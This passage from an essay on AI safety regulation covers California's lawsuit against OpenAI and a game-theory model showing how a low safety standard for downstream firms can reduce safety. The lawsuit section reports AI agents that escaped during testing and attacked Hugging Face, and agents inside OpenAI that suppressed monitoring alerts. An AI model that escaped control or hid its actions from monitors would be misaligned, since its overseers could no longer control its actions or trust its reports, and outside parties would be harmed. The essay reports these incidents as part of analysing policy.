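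The lawmakers who wrote the three state laws responded on 4 September by urging leading developers to agree voluntarily on a pace of development that outsiders could verify, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They did not want this to replace legislation, but they thought AI would probably advance faster than governments could act. Wiener also said Newsom should have signed the broader SB 1047, according to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026).

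### California sues OpenAI

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. He alleges that the company knew the models it was testing were dangerous, but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He blames the attack on a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

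The suit relies on laws that are older and more general than SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. As reported, neither claim requires an incident that meets SB 53's threshold. Managers in the 2019 survey became more concerned about accidents after they read that existing law already covered AI, and this suit gives frontier developers a concrete example of existing law being used against one of them.

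Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky conduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Such an order could cost OpenAI far more than a $1 million fine and restrict how it tests its models. As with Cruise's lost permit, managers may care more about the threat to operations than about the penalty. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

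The suit may also produce better evidence about priorities than SB 53 has. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped before they attacked Hugging Face. If the case proceeds, the state can seek messages and test records that could show what engineers knew and whether managers refused them time or staff. But other developers may conclude that keeping written warnings is legally risky, which is the problem Ramakrishnan describes in product liability.

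CBS News quotes Bonta as saying the attack was one of 80 known incidents. The complaint also cites OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. These disclosures may mean that the new safeguards were inadequate, or only that OpenAI was looking harder for failures, since it was reviewing its models' past behavior at the time.

Developers also can't be sure which state rules will last. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that Newsom signed two more bills on AI safeguards and ordered research into a "kill switch" for agents that escape control. It also reports that President Trump signed an order in 2025 to block state laws on AI safety. A manager who expects federal officials to overturn a state's rules has less reason to prepare for them.

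### How a low safety standard can make products less safe

On 18 November, California published recommendations for further legislation, including safety and security standards for AI, according to Varona (2026) in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*. Lawmakers who adopt a standard must decide which companies it applies to. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to show how applying a standard to the wrong company could reduce safety.

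Their model has a regulator and two firms. A developer builds a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. They act in this order:

1. The regulator sets a minimum safety level for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The two firms agree on how to divide the revenue.
3. The developer brings the model to some level of safety.
4. The specialist improves it further, leaves it as it is if that is legal, or withdraws, in which case neither firm earns anything.
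5. Customers buy the finished product and the firms share the revenue.

In the simplest version, customers pay more for a safer product. Let g be the safety level the developer reaches, f the final level, s the developer's share of the revenue and r the revenue from each unit of safety. The constants c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for the developer and the specialist. Their profits are:

- developer: s·r·f − c₀·g²
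- specialist: (1 − s)·r·f − c₁·(f − g)²

Because of the squares, each further improvement costs more than the last. Suppose that r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the firms split revenue equally. Without regulation, each firm earns 0.5 for every unit of safety it adds, and it stops at 0.25, where the next improvement would cost more than that. The final safety level is 0.5, and each firm makes 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25² = 0.1875.

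The regulator now requires the specialist to bring the product's safety to at least 0.4 and sets no minimum for the developer. The developer can now do no safety work, knowing that the specialist must raise safety from 0 to 0.4. The developer saves the cost of that work and makes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, more than before. The specialist makes 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.4² = 0.04, which is still better than withdrawing. Final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

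Without the rule, the developer would not take this shortcut, because if it did nothing, the specialist would add only 0.25 and the developer would make 0.125 instead of 0.1875. The rule guarantees the developer a higher minimum at the specialist's expense.

The next table applies the same formulas to other minimum levels.

| Minimum for developer | Minimum for specialist | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
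|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| None | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 0.30 | None | 0.55 | 0.185 | 0.213 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A minimum of 0.3 for the specialist changes nothing, because the developer would lose too much revenue by relying on it. Safety falls only when the minimum is between 0.375 and 0.5. A minimum above 0.5 raises safety but leaves the specialist with no profit.

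In the last row, both firms must do more than they did without regulation, and both earn more. Without regulation, each stopped early because half the revenue from its work went to the other. They could have agreed to do more, but the specialist would have gained by breaking the agreement once the developer had done its part. A legal minimum makes the specialist's promise credible. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies call for regulation. It may also be why OpenAI asked for SB 53 to be strengthened, but that request concerned OpenAI's own testing, and the model doesn't include competing developers.

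Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some minimum for the specialist will backfire whenever both firms receive part of the revenue. The range of minimums that backfire is wider when the developer receives a larger share. A developer receiving 80 percent of the revenue would cut its safety work at any minimum between about 0.30 and 0.5, while one receiving 20 percent would do so only between 0.45 and 0.5. They also solved 49,686 versions of a game in which firms choose performance as well as safety, and again found that minimums just below the unregulated level could backfire.

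"Weak" in their title refers to a low standard. Both firms obey the law fully, so the mechanism differs from the one in the experiments where a small fine seemed to weaken people's sense of duty. The developer here has no sense of duty to lose, and its situation changes only because another company must now do work that the developer used to pay for.

The result assumes that the specialist can replace the developer's safety work. A hospital software firm can add warnings and test a model's medical answers, but it probably cannot remove a dangerous capability or stop agents from escaping during the developer's own tests. The result also assumes that customers pay for safety, since otherwise neither firm would have provided any without regulation, and regulation could not reduce it. A developer that feared lawsuits or bad publicity would also have reason not to cut back.

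The numerical example also depends on a fixed split of revenue. If the firms could renegotiate after learning of the 0.4 minimum, and chose the split with the highest combined profit, they would reduce the developer's share to just under 40 percent. The developer would then earn slightly more by continuing its safety work, and final safety would stay at 0.5. In the example that Laufer and colleagues use in their proof, the minimum is 0.49 and still backfires after renegotiation, but safety falls by only 2 percent.

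The existing frontier laws do not closely resemble the case in which regulation backfires. They put their main duties on developers, and they mostly require disclosure and risk management rather than a particular level of safety. The EU also regulates companies that use or build on developers' models, but it has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, while it can already enforce those for general-purpose models. The danger described by the theoretical model would be greater if lawmakers exempted developers and set a low standard only for the hospitals, schools and software firms that adapt the developers' models.
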